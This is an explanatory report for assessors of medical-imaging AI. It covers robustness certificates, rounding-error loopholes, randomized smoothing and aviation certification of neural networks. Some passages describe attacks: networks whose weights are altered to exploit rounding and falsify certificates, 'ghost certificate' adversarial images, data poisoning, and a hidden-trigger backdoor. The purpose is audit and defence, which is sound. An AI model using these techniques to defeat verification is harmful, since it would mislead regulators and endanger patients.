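The smallest change to an 8-bit image, one step in one colour value, has an l2 size of 0.0039. The float32 counterexamples are at least 2,000 times smaller, so they can't occur between two ordinary image files. The largest float16 counterexamples are more than twice the size of that step. The bfloat16 format, which is common on AI chips, keeps only 8 significant bits. Its rounding errors can be eight times as large as those of float16, so it should give even larger counterexamples.

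Murray also tested certificates at radii between 0.141 and 0.3, which are more typical of actual use. For the ordinary float32 networks, a search among 8-bit images refuted no certificate, although it could have missed some counterexamples. Murray then altered the weights so that the networks behaved almost identically in exact arithmetic but had rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates. For CIFAR-10, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

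Rounding is probably a minor concern when a supplier trains its own network and runs it in float32. An assessor should examine it more closely when the weights come from an outside source or the network runs in 16-bit arithmetic.

### Remedies and their costs

Murray proposes a Lipschitz test that allows for rounding:

$$\text{margin}(x) > L\,\varepsilon + E_{x} + E_{\text{ball}}$$

Here margin(x) is the lead of the predicted class as the deployed computer calculates it. E_x bounds the rounding error in that lead, and E_ball bounds the rounding error at any other input within ε of x. Both terms are necessary because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to exact arithmetic, so the proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at the other input, and then to the computed margin there. The method also checks that no intermediate value becomes too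 large for the number format.

The table shows the effect on certified accuracy at float32. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

| Task | l2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
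| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 model loses more than half its certified accuracy, and the float64 measurements recover only part of the loss. The 62-class character model has the same hidden layers but loses less than one percentage point, so network size does not explain the difference. The error bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class characters. If the values in one of the supplier's X-rays are typically around 0.5, its length is about 194, so at radius 1.0 the ratio would be close to CIFAR-10's.

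In float16, the method certifies no input on any of the six tasks. Its worst-case bounds become useless once the number of products a layer adds up is near the limit below which the format represents every integer exactly, which is roughly 2,000 for float16.

This method addresses much of the ICML result because its bounds hold for every order of addition. It also issues no certificates at the usual radii for Murray's altered networks. It would probably reject the networks of Szász and colleagues, since the large numbers that produce the hidden behaviour would also inflate the error bounds. But nobody has reported that test, and the current certifier does not handle the convolutional layers in those networks.

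The method still assumes a known number format and standard rounding rules, and it doesn't cover accelerators that merge several operations into one. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, breaks these rules by replacing extremely small float32 results with zero, and offers no supported way to turn this off. An extension of the theory covers that case, but unlike the main theory, it has no machine-checked proof. The certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

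Fixed-point arithmetic represents every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step. Addition then works as it does for integers, giving the same result in any order as long as no sum leaves the permitted range. Jia and Rinard suggest making the steps coarse enough that a final rounding removes any remaining error, so that every implementation returns the same output. This would prevent the attacks based on the order of addition. It would also prevent those based on precision if the proof covers the integer format the hospital uses.

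A proof about the original network does not apply to the integer version, so the supplier would need a verifier that models the integer network. That network may also be less accurate. An assessor should ask whether the whole network runs in fixed point, since software advertised as using 8-bit arithmetic often keeps some layers in floating point.

**A fixed deployment environment** is the third option. If the computer always adds in the same known order, interval bounds are practically sound as long as the verifier follows that order and uses the same format and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove this for sums. This fully answers their objection for that one environment, but they do not provide such a verifier. They also suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard in general, which would rule out the obvious way of covering all environments at once.

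The supplier would have to know the exact sequence of operations, which chip makers do not always publish. It would also have to force the software to repeat that sequence, which usually makes the software slower. After every driver update, the supplier would have to check again whether the certificate holds.

Randomized smoothing, the likely source of the supplier's 70%, avoids part of the problem. Its theorem covers networks that round, provided the certifier samples the same network the hospital runs. But the theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, while a computer rounds the noise and then rounds its sum with the image. This rounding should hardly matter for an ordinary network, but a malicious developer could in principle design one that recovers information about the clean image from the last bits of the noisy values.

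### A checklist for the assessor

Rounding is the subtlest way the certified and deployed systems can differ, and in an honest company it's probably the least damaging. Shipping the wrong version of the model does far more harm, and an assessor can detect this mistake without numerical analysis.

| Item | What the file should record | What to do if the product differs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the certified model file | Certify again, unless the numbers are identical and only the file format changed |
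| Number format | Format of the weights, intermediate values and sums in every layer | Certify again, or show that an error bound covers the new format |
| Hardware and software | Processor, driver and library versions, batch size, settings that fix the order of operations | Show that an error bound covers the change, or repeat the analysis |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, resizing, compression and rescaling, and the point at which the tool measured the radius | Convert the radius if possible, otherwise certify again |
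| Quantization | Whether anyone reduced the precision of the weights after certification, including automatically during installation | Certify the quantized network |
| Smoothing | Whether the product runs the smoothed or the plain classifier, with σ, the number of noisy copies and the rule for abstaining | If it runs the plain one, disregard the smoothing certificates |

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. The assessor compares the hash in the certification report with the hash of the weights file on the device. A match shows that the weights are the same, but the software that runs them may still differ.

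Preprocessing can change what a radius means even if the network stays the same. Many systems subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the tool measured a radius of 1.0 after this step, the certificate covers changes of only up to 0.25 in the original pixel values.

Quantization is especially easy to overlook because engineers often do it last, to make a finished model smaller and faster. If the two-input network from the discussion of bound propagation is quantized to steps of 0.25, its weights stay the same but the constant −0.2 becomes −0.25. The margin at (0.6, 0.4) falls from 0.4 to 0.35, and the largest l-infinity change that the network withstands falls from 0.1 to 0.0875. A certificate for ε = 0.09 that is correct for the original network is therefore false for the quantized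 one, even though both networks give the same answer at (0.6, 0.4).

Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. The X-ray supplier could include such a statement in its technical file, and a contract with an outside developer should require one.

The assessor can also ask the supplier to rerun its 1,000 test images on the hospital's hardware, with the hospital's batch size, and compare the scores with those in the file. This would catch a wrong preprocessing step, and it would have exposed the networks whose accuracy dropped to 0.11%. A network that fails only on a few unusual images could still pass.

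### Which changes void the certificate

Retraining a model, even slightly, voids its robustness certificate because the theorem was about the old weights. Quantization and pruning, which removes weights to save computation, also void it. Changes to the display or to the hospital's patient records do not affect the certificate, though they may create other risks. A library update may change the order in which numbers are added. A bound that covers every order still holds after the update if the number format and rounding rules stay the same, but an analysis tied to one order does not.

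The supplier can sometimes adjust an existing certificate instead of starting again. Suppose smoothing with σ = 0.5 gave an X-ray a vote share of at least 99%, and therefore a radius of 1.163. If the supplier can show that the quantized network disagrees with the original on at most 0.1% of the noisy copies, the vote share is still at least 98.9% and the radius is 1.145. The supplier would have to estimate the disagreement by sampling, so the error probability of that estimate adds to that of the original certificate.

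The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change made after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Under device law, the notified body must also approve changes to a device it has assessed if they could affect safety or performance.

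A change can void the mathematical certificate without being a substantial modification. A provider that retrains the network every year can describe this in the original assessment, along with the procedure for computing new certificates and the lowest certified accuracy it will accept. Retraining within those limits is then a planned change. Under the Act's explicit rule for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

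Conversely, if the provider sold the classifier for sorting an archive and now markets it for emergency triage, the robustness certificates still hold, but the provider needs a new assessment.

Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. A hospital that quantized the classifier to run it on older computers would void the supplier's certificates. If the change affected compliance, the hospital could also become legally responsible for the system's robustness.

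## Judging what a valid certificate leaves out

Suppose the supplier's certificates are correct, even allowing for rounding errors, and the hospital runs the smoothed classifier they describe. The assessor still has to compare the changes the certificates cover with the changes that could happen to an X-ray in use.

### What fits inside an l2 radius of 1.0

The table gives the l2 size of several changes to one of the supplier's images, assuming that the software copies the scanner's grey values into all three channels. A step is one level on a 256-level grey scale.

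| Change | l2 size | Within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| One channel of one pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| One whole pixel goes from black to white | 1.73 | No |
| 65,025 of the 150,528 values rise by one step | 1.00 | Yes |
| Every value rises by one step | 1.52 | No |
| A line 40 pixels long and 1 pixel wide gets 23 steps darker | 0.99 | Yes |
| A bone edge 200 pixels long, with a contrast of half the scale, moves by one pixel | 12.2 | No |

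The largest uniform change inside the ball is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is 0.66 of one 8-bit step. An 8-bit image can store only whole steps, so the certificate does not cover any uniform brightening of the whole image.

Cullen and colleagues give a theorem for converting between norms. If an input has d numbers and a certified radius r_p in the lp norm, the certificate rules out class changes in the lq norm only up to

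$$r_q = \min\left(d^{1/q - 1/p},\ 1\right) r_p$$

Adversarial examples may exist beyond r_q even when the certificate is valid. For the l-infinity norm, 1/q is 0, so converting the supplier's l2 radius means dividing it by √150,528, or about 388. Converting an l-infinity radius to l2 leaves it unchanged, but l-infinity radii are small to begin with. A certificate at l-infinity radius 2/255 covers brightening the whole image by two steps, but not changing a single value by three.

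An attacker can therefore evade a certificate by choosing a perturbation that is small in a different norm. A supplier that uses randomized smoothing can do little about this on large images. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a proof that, for p above 2, the largest lp radius smoothing can certify from vote shares alone shrinks with the input dimension d as d^(1/p − 1/2). For l-infinity, this is the same factor of 1/√d.

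### A certified answer can be wrong

Cullen and colleagues also prove that a certificate can belong to a correct or an incorrect class, so having one does not show whether anyone has attacked the input. The certified distance may run from a clean image to an adversarial one, from an adversarial image back to the correct class, or from one wrong class to another.

In one example, a constant classifier assigns the same class a probability of 0.75 for every image, even a blank one. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image a radius of 0.34. Certified accuracy may not expose such a classifier. If 700 of 1,000 test X-rays show no fracture, a network that always answers "no fracture" has 70% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The assessor should ask for certified accuracy on fractures alone.

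The definitions in research papers often obscure this problem. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) defines the radius as the distance to the nearest input whose predicted class differs from the true label, so a misclassified image has a radius of zero. Without the true label, software in a hospital can only measure the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. This distance equals the paper's radius for correctly classified images but can be much larger for misclassified ones.

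Attackers can alter an image so that a classifier mislabels it and still certifies the result. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) showed a photograph with a certified radius of 0.13 and an altered version that a smoothed classifier mislabelled with a radius of 0.24. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) did this with much smaller alterations, assuming the attacker knows the network's weights. One of their photographs had a certified radius of 0.40, and the attacked version was misclassified with a radius of 1.23.

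Both certificates were valid. The attacked photograph was an l2 distance of 4 from the original, ten times the original's certified radius, so the first certificate did not cover it. On an image of the supplier's size, an l2 distance of 4 amounts to changing every value by less than three steps. Vo and colleagues advise caution about using certificates as evidence that a label is correct. If the X-ray device displayed the radius as a confidence score, it could mislead the radiologist most when someone had tampered with the image.

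If a certificate computed on the received image has a radius of 1.0, it still shows that no tampering with an l2 size of up to 1.0 changed the answer, as in the liability example about detector noise. But the supplier needs a reason to think that attackers would stay within 1.0.

The supplier should also restrict access to the radii of individual images. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes how an attacker can use certificates to find better adversarial examples, since a radius reveals where no adversarial example exists. The instructions for use can instead give an overall curve of certified accuracy against radius, which doesn't reveal the radius of any single image.

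### The true class can change inside the ball

A thin fracture could look much like the dark line in the table, which has an l2 size of 0.99. If a healthy X-ray has a "no fracture" certificate at radius 1.0, the certificate proves that the network would miss such a fracture in that image. A larger radius would be worse, because the network would also miss fractures that are easier to see.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a handwritten-digit classifier with 87% certified accuracy at l-infinity radius 0.4. They altered digits within that radius until people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the people on 60% of the images that a program altered, and on only 12% of those that the researchers altered by hand.

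This happens because the l2 norm is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Brightening the supplier's image by one step is harmless but has a larger l2 size than the dark line, which might be a fracture, so any l2 radius that includes the brightening also includes the line. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has an l2 size of 19, about the same as brightening an image of the supplier's size by 12 steps. They also prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

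A radius of 0.4 allows each value to change by 102 steps, far more than anyone can certify on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose handwritten digits for that reason. For most photographs the problem is still theoretical, but it could arise much sooner in medical imaging, where a diagnosis may depend on a few faint pixels. Before fixing a radius, the supplier could ask radiologists to mark the faintest fractures that matter, then calculate the l2 size of those fractures.

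### Natural changes and new patients

Blur, fog and poor contrast usually change an image by far more than a certified radius. The certificates for the original images remain true, but they do not cover the altered images, which need new certificates.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) reports such certificates for smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The classifiers performed fairly well under noise and compression. For brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow, the average certified radius fell by up to 54%, which reflects both lost accuracy and smaller radii. Networks trained for robustness without certificates stayed accurate on the corrupted photographs, so the photographs were not simply too hard to classify. Exposure and contrast also vary between X-ray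 machines, so the supplier's 70% may not hold at a hospital with different equipment.

Certified accuracy is also a poor guide to which network handles such changes best. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested networks on corrupted handwritten digits. Training for certification helped with some corruptions and hurt with others, and the networks' ranking by certified accuracy did not closely match their ranking on the corrupted digits.

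A new patient's X-ray will almost certainly lie outside all 700 certified balls, even if it comes from the same scanner. If the values in two X-rays typically differ by 0.1, the images are about 39 apart in l2 distance. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) used this gap to attack classifiers by generating new handwritten digits instead of altering existing ones. The method caused errors in a classifier that had certificates for 94.2% of the standard test digits at l-infinity radius 0.1.

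For new patients, the 700 certificates provide a statistical estimate. If the 1,000 test images are a random sample of the hospital's X-rays, we can be 95% confident that between about 67% and 73% of all its X-rays would have a correct, certified answer. The estimate becomes outdated when the patients or the equipment change. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and concluded that robustness evidence is specific to the conditions of the test. They list changes in production data among the reasons to reassess a system after deployment.

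### Poisoned training data

Someone who tampers with the training data can weaken a network before anyone certifies it. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that adds images that are hard to spot because they are only slightly distorted and have correct labels. The attack cut the average certified radius of one chosen class by more than 30%. If the chosen class were "fracture", a file that reported only the overall 70% could hide much of the damage.

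A hidden trigger can be harder to detect than smaller radii. Suppose a poisoned network answers "no fracture" whenever a white square of 5 by 5 pixels appears on a black part of the image. Adding the square changes the image by an l2 distance of 8.7, so all 700 certificates at radius 1.0 can be true of this network. A separate family of certificates covers poisoning by showing that a prediction stays the same when an attacker changes up to a certain number of training examples, but the supplier's file doesn't contain any.

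### The other 300 test images

Certification at a preset radius is a yes-or-no decision, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. A correctly classified image with a radius of 0.99 therefore counts the same in the supplier's figure as a misclassified one. The assessor needs a breakdown, which might look like this:

| Result | Test images |
|---|---|
| Correct, radius at least 1.0 | 700 |
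| Correct, radius below 1.0 | 190 |
| Classifier abstained | 40 |
| Wrong, radius below 1.0 | 50 |
| Wrong, radius at least 1.0 | 20 |

The number of images in the second row, 190, depends on the radius the supplier chooses. *CEAR* (2026) reports that certified accuracy fell steadily as the radius increased for every method it compared, so the supplier has to fix the radius before testing.

The 20 images in the last row are the most worrying. Their errors are stable, so a second exposure with slightly different noise would probably get the same wrong answer and might reassure the doctor. The assessor should look at these images individually and check whether the full 300 include an unusual number of fractures, children or images from one scanner.

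The device could also use certificates to check each image in daily use. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that "certified defence" can mean training a network to limit its worst-case error, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or checking each input at runtime and abstaining when the check fails. The supplier has only measured certified accuracy. Without a runtime check, its device would answer on 960 of the images in this example and get 70 wrong, an error rate of 7.3%. If it answered only when it could certify radius 1.0, it would answer on 720 and get 20 wrong, or 2.8%, but a radiologist would have to read the other 280 unaided.

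The device has to apply this check to the whole X-ray, after the vote. If it instead discards individual noisy copies on which the network is unsure, the usual radius formula no longer holds. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains that altering the image also changes how many copies the filter keeps, which the smoothing theorem does not allow for.

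Suppose the filter keeps one copy in ten, and 90% of those vote "fracture". With σ = 0.5, putting 90% and 10% into the formula gives a radius of 0.64. Khilji and colleagues prove that the votes should be counted as shares of all copies, including the discarded ones. The shares are then 9% and 1%, and the radius is 0.25. In a released system with such a filter, they found inputs whose class changed within the wrongly computed radius.

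### Certificates for rotation, shape and style

A supplier that expects rotated images can certify rotation directly. The set of inputs then consists of every version of the image rotated by up to, say, 10 degrees. The difficulty is that each pixel value follows a complicated curve as the angle changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, handle it as follows:

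1. They split the range of angles into small intervals, often one degree wide.
2. For each pixel, they compute the value at several angles in the interval and fit one straight line below these points and another above them.
3. The curve could still cross a line between the sampled angles, so they use a Lipschitz bound on how fast it can change to move both lines outwards until they are certain to enclose it.
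4. They pass the lines to an ordinary verifier, which checks whether the class can change anywhere between them.

The tool Super-DeepG does this on a graphics card and is up to 526 times faster than its predecessor. The table shows some of its results.

| Images | Change in either direction | Correct without the change | Correct and certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
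| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Shift up to one pixel | 99% | 98% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | 26% | 13% | 1.3 |

These certificates cover changes far larger than any l2 radius in use, with little loss of accuracy on the small images. They are possible because a rotation has only one unknown, the angle, while an l2 ball around one of the supplier's images has 150,528. On TinyImageNet, which remains difficult, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images at up to 5 degrees on a network without special training for rotation. The method covers only classification so far, and Cohen and colleagues plan to extend it to detecting runways.

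Rotation here means turning a finished image and calculating the new pixel values by interpolation. If a patient holds an arm at a different angle to the X-ray beam, the bones overlap differently, and a rotation certificate does not cover that change. The certificate also doesn't cover a rotated image with added noise unless the specification includes both.

No formula describes how fog, a facial expression or a different scanner changes an image. Researchers have therefore used generative models, which produce images from a short list of numbers, and certified robustness to changes in those numbers. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does this with randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise to the generator's input to certify robustness to geometric changes, and randomly switches concepts on or off for changes of meaning. Such a certificate covers only images that the generator can produce,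 and training the generator requires many examples of the change.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra data by describing the change in words. A vision-language model converts images and texts into vectors and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's. The vectors of two prompts, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane. The method rotates the part of the image's vector that lies in this plane from the first prompt towards the second. Each class's score then follows a sine wave, so the method can calculate exactly where the predicted class changes. In the paper's example, the prediction stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way and then becomes "samosa".

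The calculation is exact, but it applies to a path through the model's own vectors. Yang and colleagues assume that similarity to a prompt's vector measures how strongly an image has the property. They report that their certificates match the changes in prediction on generated and real images, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. An applicant who used this method to certify robustness to "a blurred X-ray" would have to show that actual blurred X-rays lie near the path. The more realistic the change, the more the certificate depends on a model of that change, which somebody has to validate by testing.

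### The case for a small guarantee

Mangal and colleagues accept that the usual threat model is both too weak, because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong, because it gives them control of every pixel. They still defend robustness under this model as a minimum requirement. If an invisible change to an image alters a network's answer, the network is probably relying on features that have little to do with the diagnosis, and there is little reason to trust it with larger changes. They also doubt that anyone can formalize what it means for two images to look alike, so a perfect threat model may never exist.

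Their strongest argument is that a certificate also excludes attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the supplier never has to repeat that part of the work for the same model. Certificates are also useful for comparing networks, if the test images, norm and radius are the same, and for finding fragile inputs. If X-rays of wrists have much smaller radii than X-rays of legs, the supplier knows where to collect more training data. Cullen and colleagues accept that radii can help rank risks, but only as a rule of thumb, and they consider a missing certificate the most reliable signal the technique offers. They still fear that certificates will lead people to neglect other protections, which they call "security theater".

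The defence holds when a supplier presents the certificate as a minimum. It does not show that passing the minimum predicts good performance under natural changes, and the results on corrupted images suggest that it often doesn't. A notified body could reasonably count a very low certified accuracy against a product, but a high one should not excuse the supplier from testing the product with different exposures, patient positions and scanners.

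### Which regulatory statements a certificate supports

The table applies this to statements that the supplier might want to make in its technical file.

| Statement | Does the certificate support it? |
|---|---|
| On 700 of 1,000 listed test images, the answer is correct and no change of l2 size up to 1.0 alters it | Yes, with the error probability that the supplier set for each image |
| The system includes a measure to prevent adversarial examples (Article 15, paragraph 5) | Yes, for changes up to that size and only if the product runs the smoothed classifier |
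| Sensor noise does not change the answer on those 700 images (paragraph 4) | Only if the noise has an l2 size of at most 1.0 |
| About 70% of a hospital's X-rays would get a correct, certified answer | Only if the test images are a random sample of that hospital's X-rays |
| The system tolerates changes in exposure or positioning | No |
| An X-ray with a large certified radius has the right diagnosis | No |
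| Nobody has tampered with this X-ray or the training data | No |
| The system has an appropriate level of robustness | No, although the certificate can be part of the evidence |

The statement about sensor noise is harder to support than it looks. Independent noise with a standard deviation of one step in every value has an l2 size of about 1.52, so the supplier would have to show that the standard deviation of the detector's noise stays below 0.66 of a step. For ordinary noise, better evidence would come from running the classifier a few thousand times with the detector's actual noise and counting how often the answer changes. The smoothed classifier already votes on copies with far stronger random noise.

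A certificate helps most with the statement about adversarial examples. The supplier still has to explain who could alter an X-ray between the scanner and the network, and why that person would keep the change below 1.0. An attacker with access to the hospital's image archive could swap two patients' files instead.

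## How aviation regulators use formal proofs

Civil aviation has an agreed way to count a mathematical proof as certification evidence, which the AI Act still lacks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software, and its supplement DO-333 sets out when a proof can replace tests. The committee behind both documents wrote them for ordinary programs. The authorities are still working out what a proof can replace for neural networks, starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

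### What a proof replaces in ordinary software

DO-178C sorts software by the worst effect of a failure: catastrophic (level A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or none (E). Higher levels have more objectives. Two of these are that the compiled program meets its requirements and that it handles abnormal inputs. Developers normally show both by testing. They also trace requirements down to the code that implements them, and at levels A to C they measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program can do something nobody asked for.

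Before the supplement, a developer could offer a proof instead of a test, but had to persuade the authority without agreed criteria. Developers had complained to the standards bodies about this, according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides from the time of the drafting.

DO-333 gives credit one objective at a time. Suppose a function calculates an elevator command from two 16-bit sensor values, and the requirement is that the command never exceeds 10 degrees. The inputs have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. A test suite might try a few dozen of them, while a proof covers them all. To use the proof instead of the tests, the developer must:

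1. write the requirement in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and show that it matches the original wording
2. justify that the method is sound
3. list the proof's assumptions and justify each one
4. show by other means what test coverage would have shown, including that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them

The third item can create a lot of work. If the proof assumes that both sensor values lie within a certain range, the developer also has to identify and verify the code that rejects values outside that range.

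Engineers often prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiled program. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, deals only with this problem. The developer can analyse the compiled program directly or show that compiling preserved the property. Either way, the developer must still run some tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a proof about a program does not show that the hardware runs it correctly.

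Official recognition did not lead to quick adoption. NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write worked examples for developers and authorities, published as *DO-333 case studies*. Yet Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, reported that five years after the supplement's adoption no avionics project had acknowledged using it. Moy, whose employer AdaCore sells verification tools, blamed the lack of a consensus on how to apply it. If a European AI standard names formal verification as a way to comply, providers will probably need worked examples and a few accepted cases before many try it.

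### Why a trained network breaks the chain

No one can trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a network's layers, neurons and weights, and the lines of code that run it, do not represent design choices that come from particular requirements. The requirements are also incomplete, because much of the intended behaviour exists only in the training data.

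Test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. An ordinary program takes different branches for different inputs, so untested code shows up in the coverage results. A neural network runs practically the same calculation every time, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Coverage is the usual check for unintended behaviour, and it would pass a network that nobody had properly tested.

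EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which means controlling the data and the training as strictly as engineers normally control the code. It grew out of a project with the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA announced that the project had produced a W-shaped development process. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds a second V for preparing data, training the model and verifying what it learned. The follow-up report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), made it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the model moves from the development computer to the one on the aircraft.

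A proof could fill part of the gap that coverage leaves, since it can rule out unintended behaviour over a whole region of inputs. But the terms used in aviation can differ from those in machine-learning research. Cofer uses "stability" for the response to small changes around training points, which is close to what machine-learning researchers call local robustness. In that usage, "robustness" means behaviour near the edge of the operational design domain, the counterpart of abnormal inputs in ordinary software. Bezzecchi and colleagues use "robustness" for both. An applicant who submits a robustness certificate as evidence of "robustness" may therefore have addressed only the stability objective.

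### ACAS Xu

The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an avionics computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, which take up a few megabytes in total, to imitate the table. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (ρ), its direction (θ), its relative heading (ψ) and the two speeds. The network scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

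Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with an early SMT-based verifier. In feet, radians and feet per second, the third property applies to inputs that satisfy

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which means the system must never report that all is well when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards it. The researchers proved this for all 42 networks they tried. They proved most of the other properties, found counterexamples to two and ran out of time on one. Some proofs took more than a day.

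These proofs cover much more than the X-ray supplier's certificates, each of which concerns a single image. The ACAS Xu property covers every encounter of a certain kind, including those never tested.

Later verifiers solved most of the computing problem. The competition VNN-COMP uses the same ten properties, and its 2026 winner settled all 186 of the resulting verification problems. Cofer describes how Collins used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to analyse another collision-avoidance network, from Boeing. The analysis showed that the network always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. However, it did not always turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which the engineers had not intended.

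Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that the system prevents collisions. In the third property, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so they will meet in less than a second. By then, even the right advisory comes too late. Avoiding a collision depends on the sequence of advisories over the preceding minute and on how the aircraft responds to each one, and the proof does not cover that closed loop.

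In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the system assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found encounters in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

The proofs also assume that the inputs are exact. If the direction sensor can be wrong by 0.02 radians, an aircraft at 0.06 may appear to be at 0.08, where the property no longer applies. Engineers can fix this by proving the property for a wider region if they know the largest possible error. A wrong entry in the original table is harder to deal with. The designers calculated the table from models of how aircraft move and how operators react, and a network that matches the table perfectly will reproduce any mistake in those models.

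### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

In 2023, EASA and Collins published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project on using formal methods for learning assurance. According to EASA's summary, the test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not immediately affect a flight.

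The network outputs a number instead of a class, so "the class does not change" is no use as a specification. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, gives a suitable formula for local stability, written for networks that replace a slower engineering model:

$$\max_{Z \in \Omega}\ \max_i\ \max\big(f_i(Z) - u_i(X),\ \ l_i(X) - f_i(Z)\big) \le 0$$

X is the measured input, Ω contains all inputs close to it (within 5% in Ducoffe's illustration), and l and u are the lowest and highest acceptable values of each output. If the estimator predicts 400 hours for a bearing and the engineers accept anything from 380 to 420, the verifier searches Ω for readings that push the estimate outside those limits.

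ForMuLA also checked monotonicity, meaning that a bearing's estimated life must not rise as its wear readings rise. This requirement comes from physics, so it tests whether the network has learned something true about bearings. X-ray classifiers have no equivalent requirement, because no law relates the brightness of one pixel to the chance of a fracture. As with the constant classifier, though, a network that always output "400 hours" would pass both checks.

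EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet the certification objectives for stability, robustness and intended behaviour set out in its guidance. The project used statistical methods for data quality. It did not recommend any particular tool, and its main reservation was that the tools needed further development before they could scale to networks with many inputs.

The findings fed into a larger research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis worked for two years. EASA describes the aim as finding concrete means of compliance, which are methods that an applicant can use and an authority will accept. MLEAP covered data quality, generalisation (performance on unseen inputs) and robustness.

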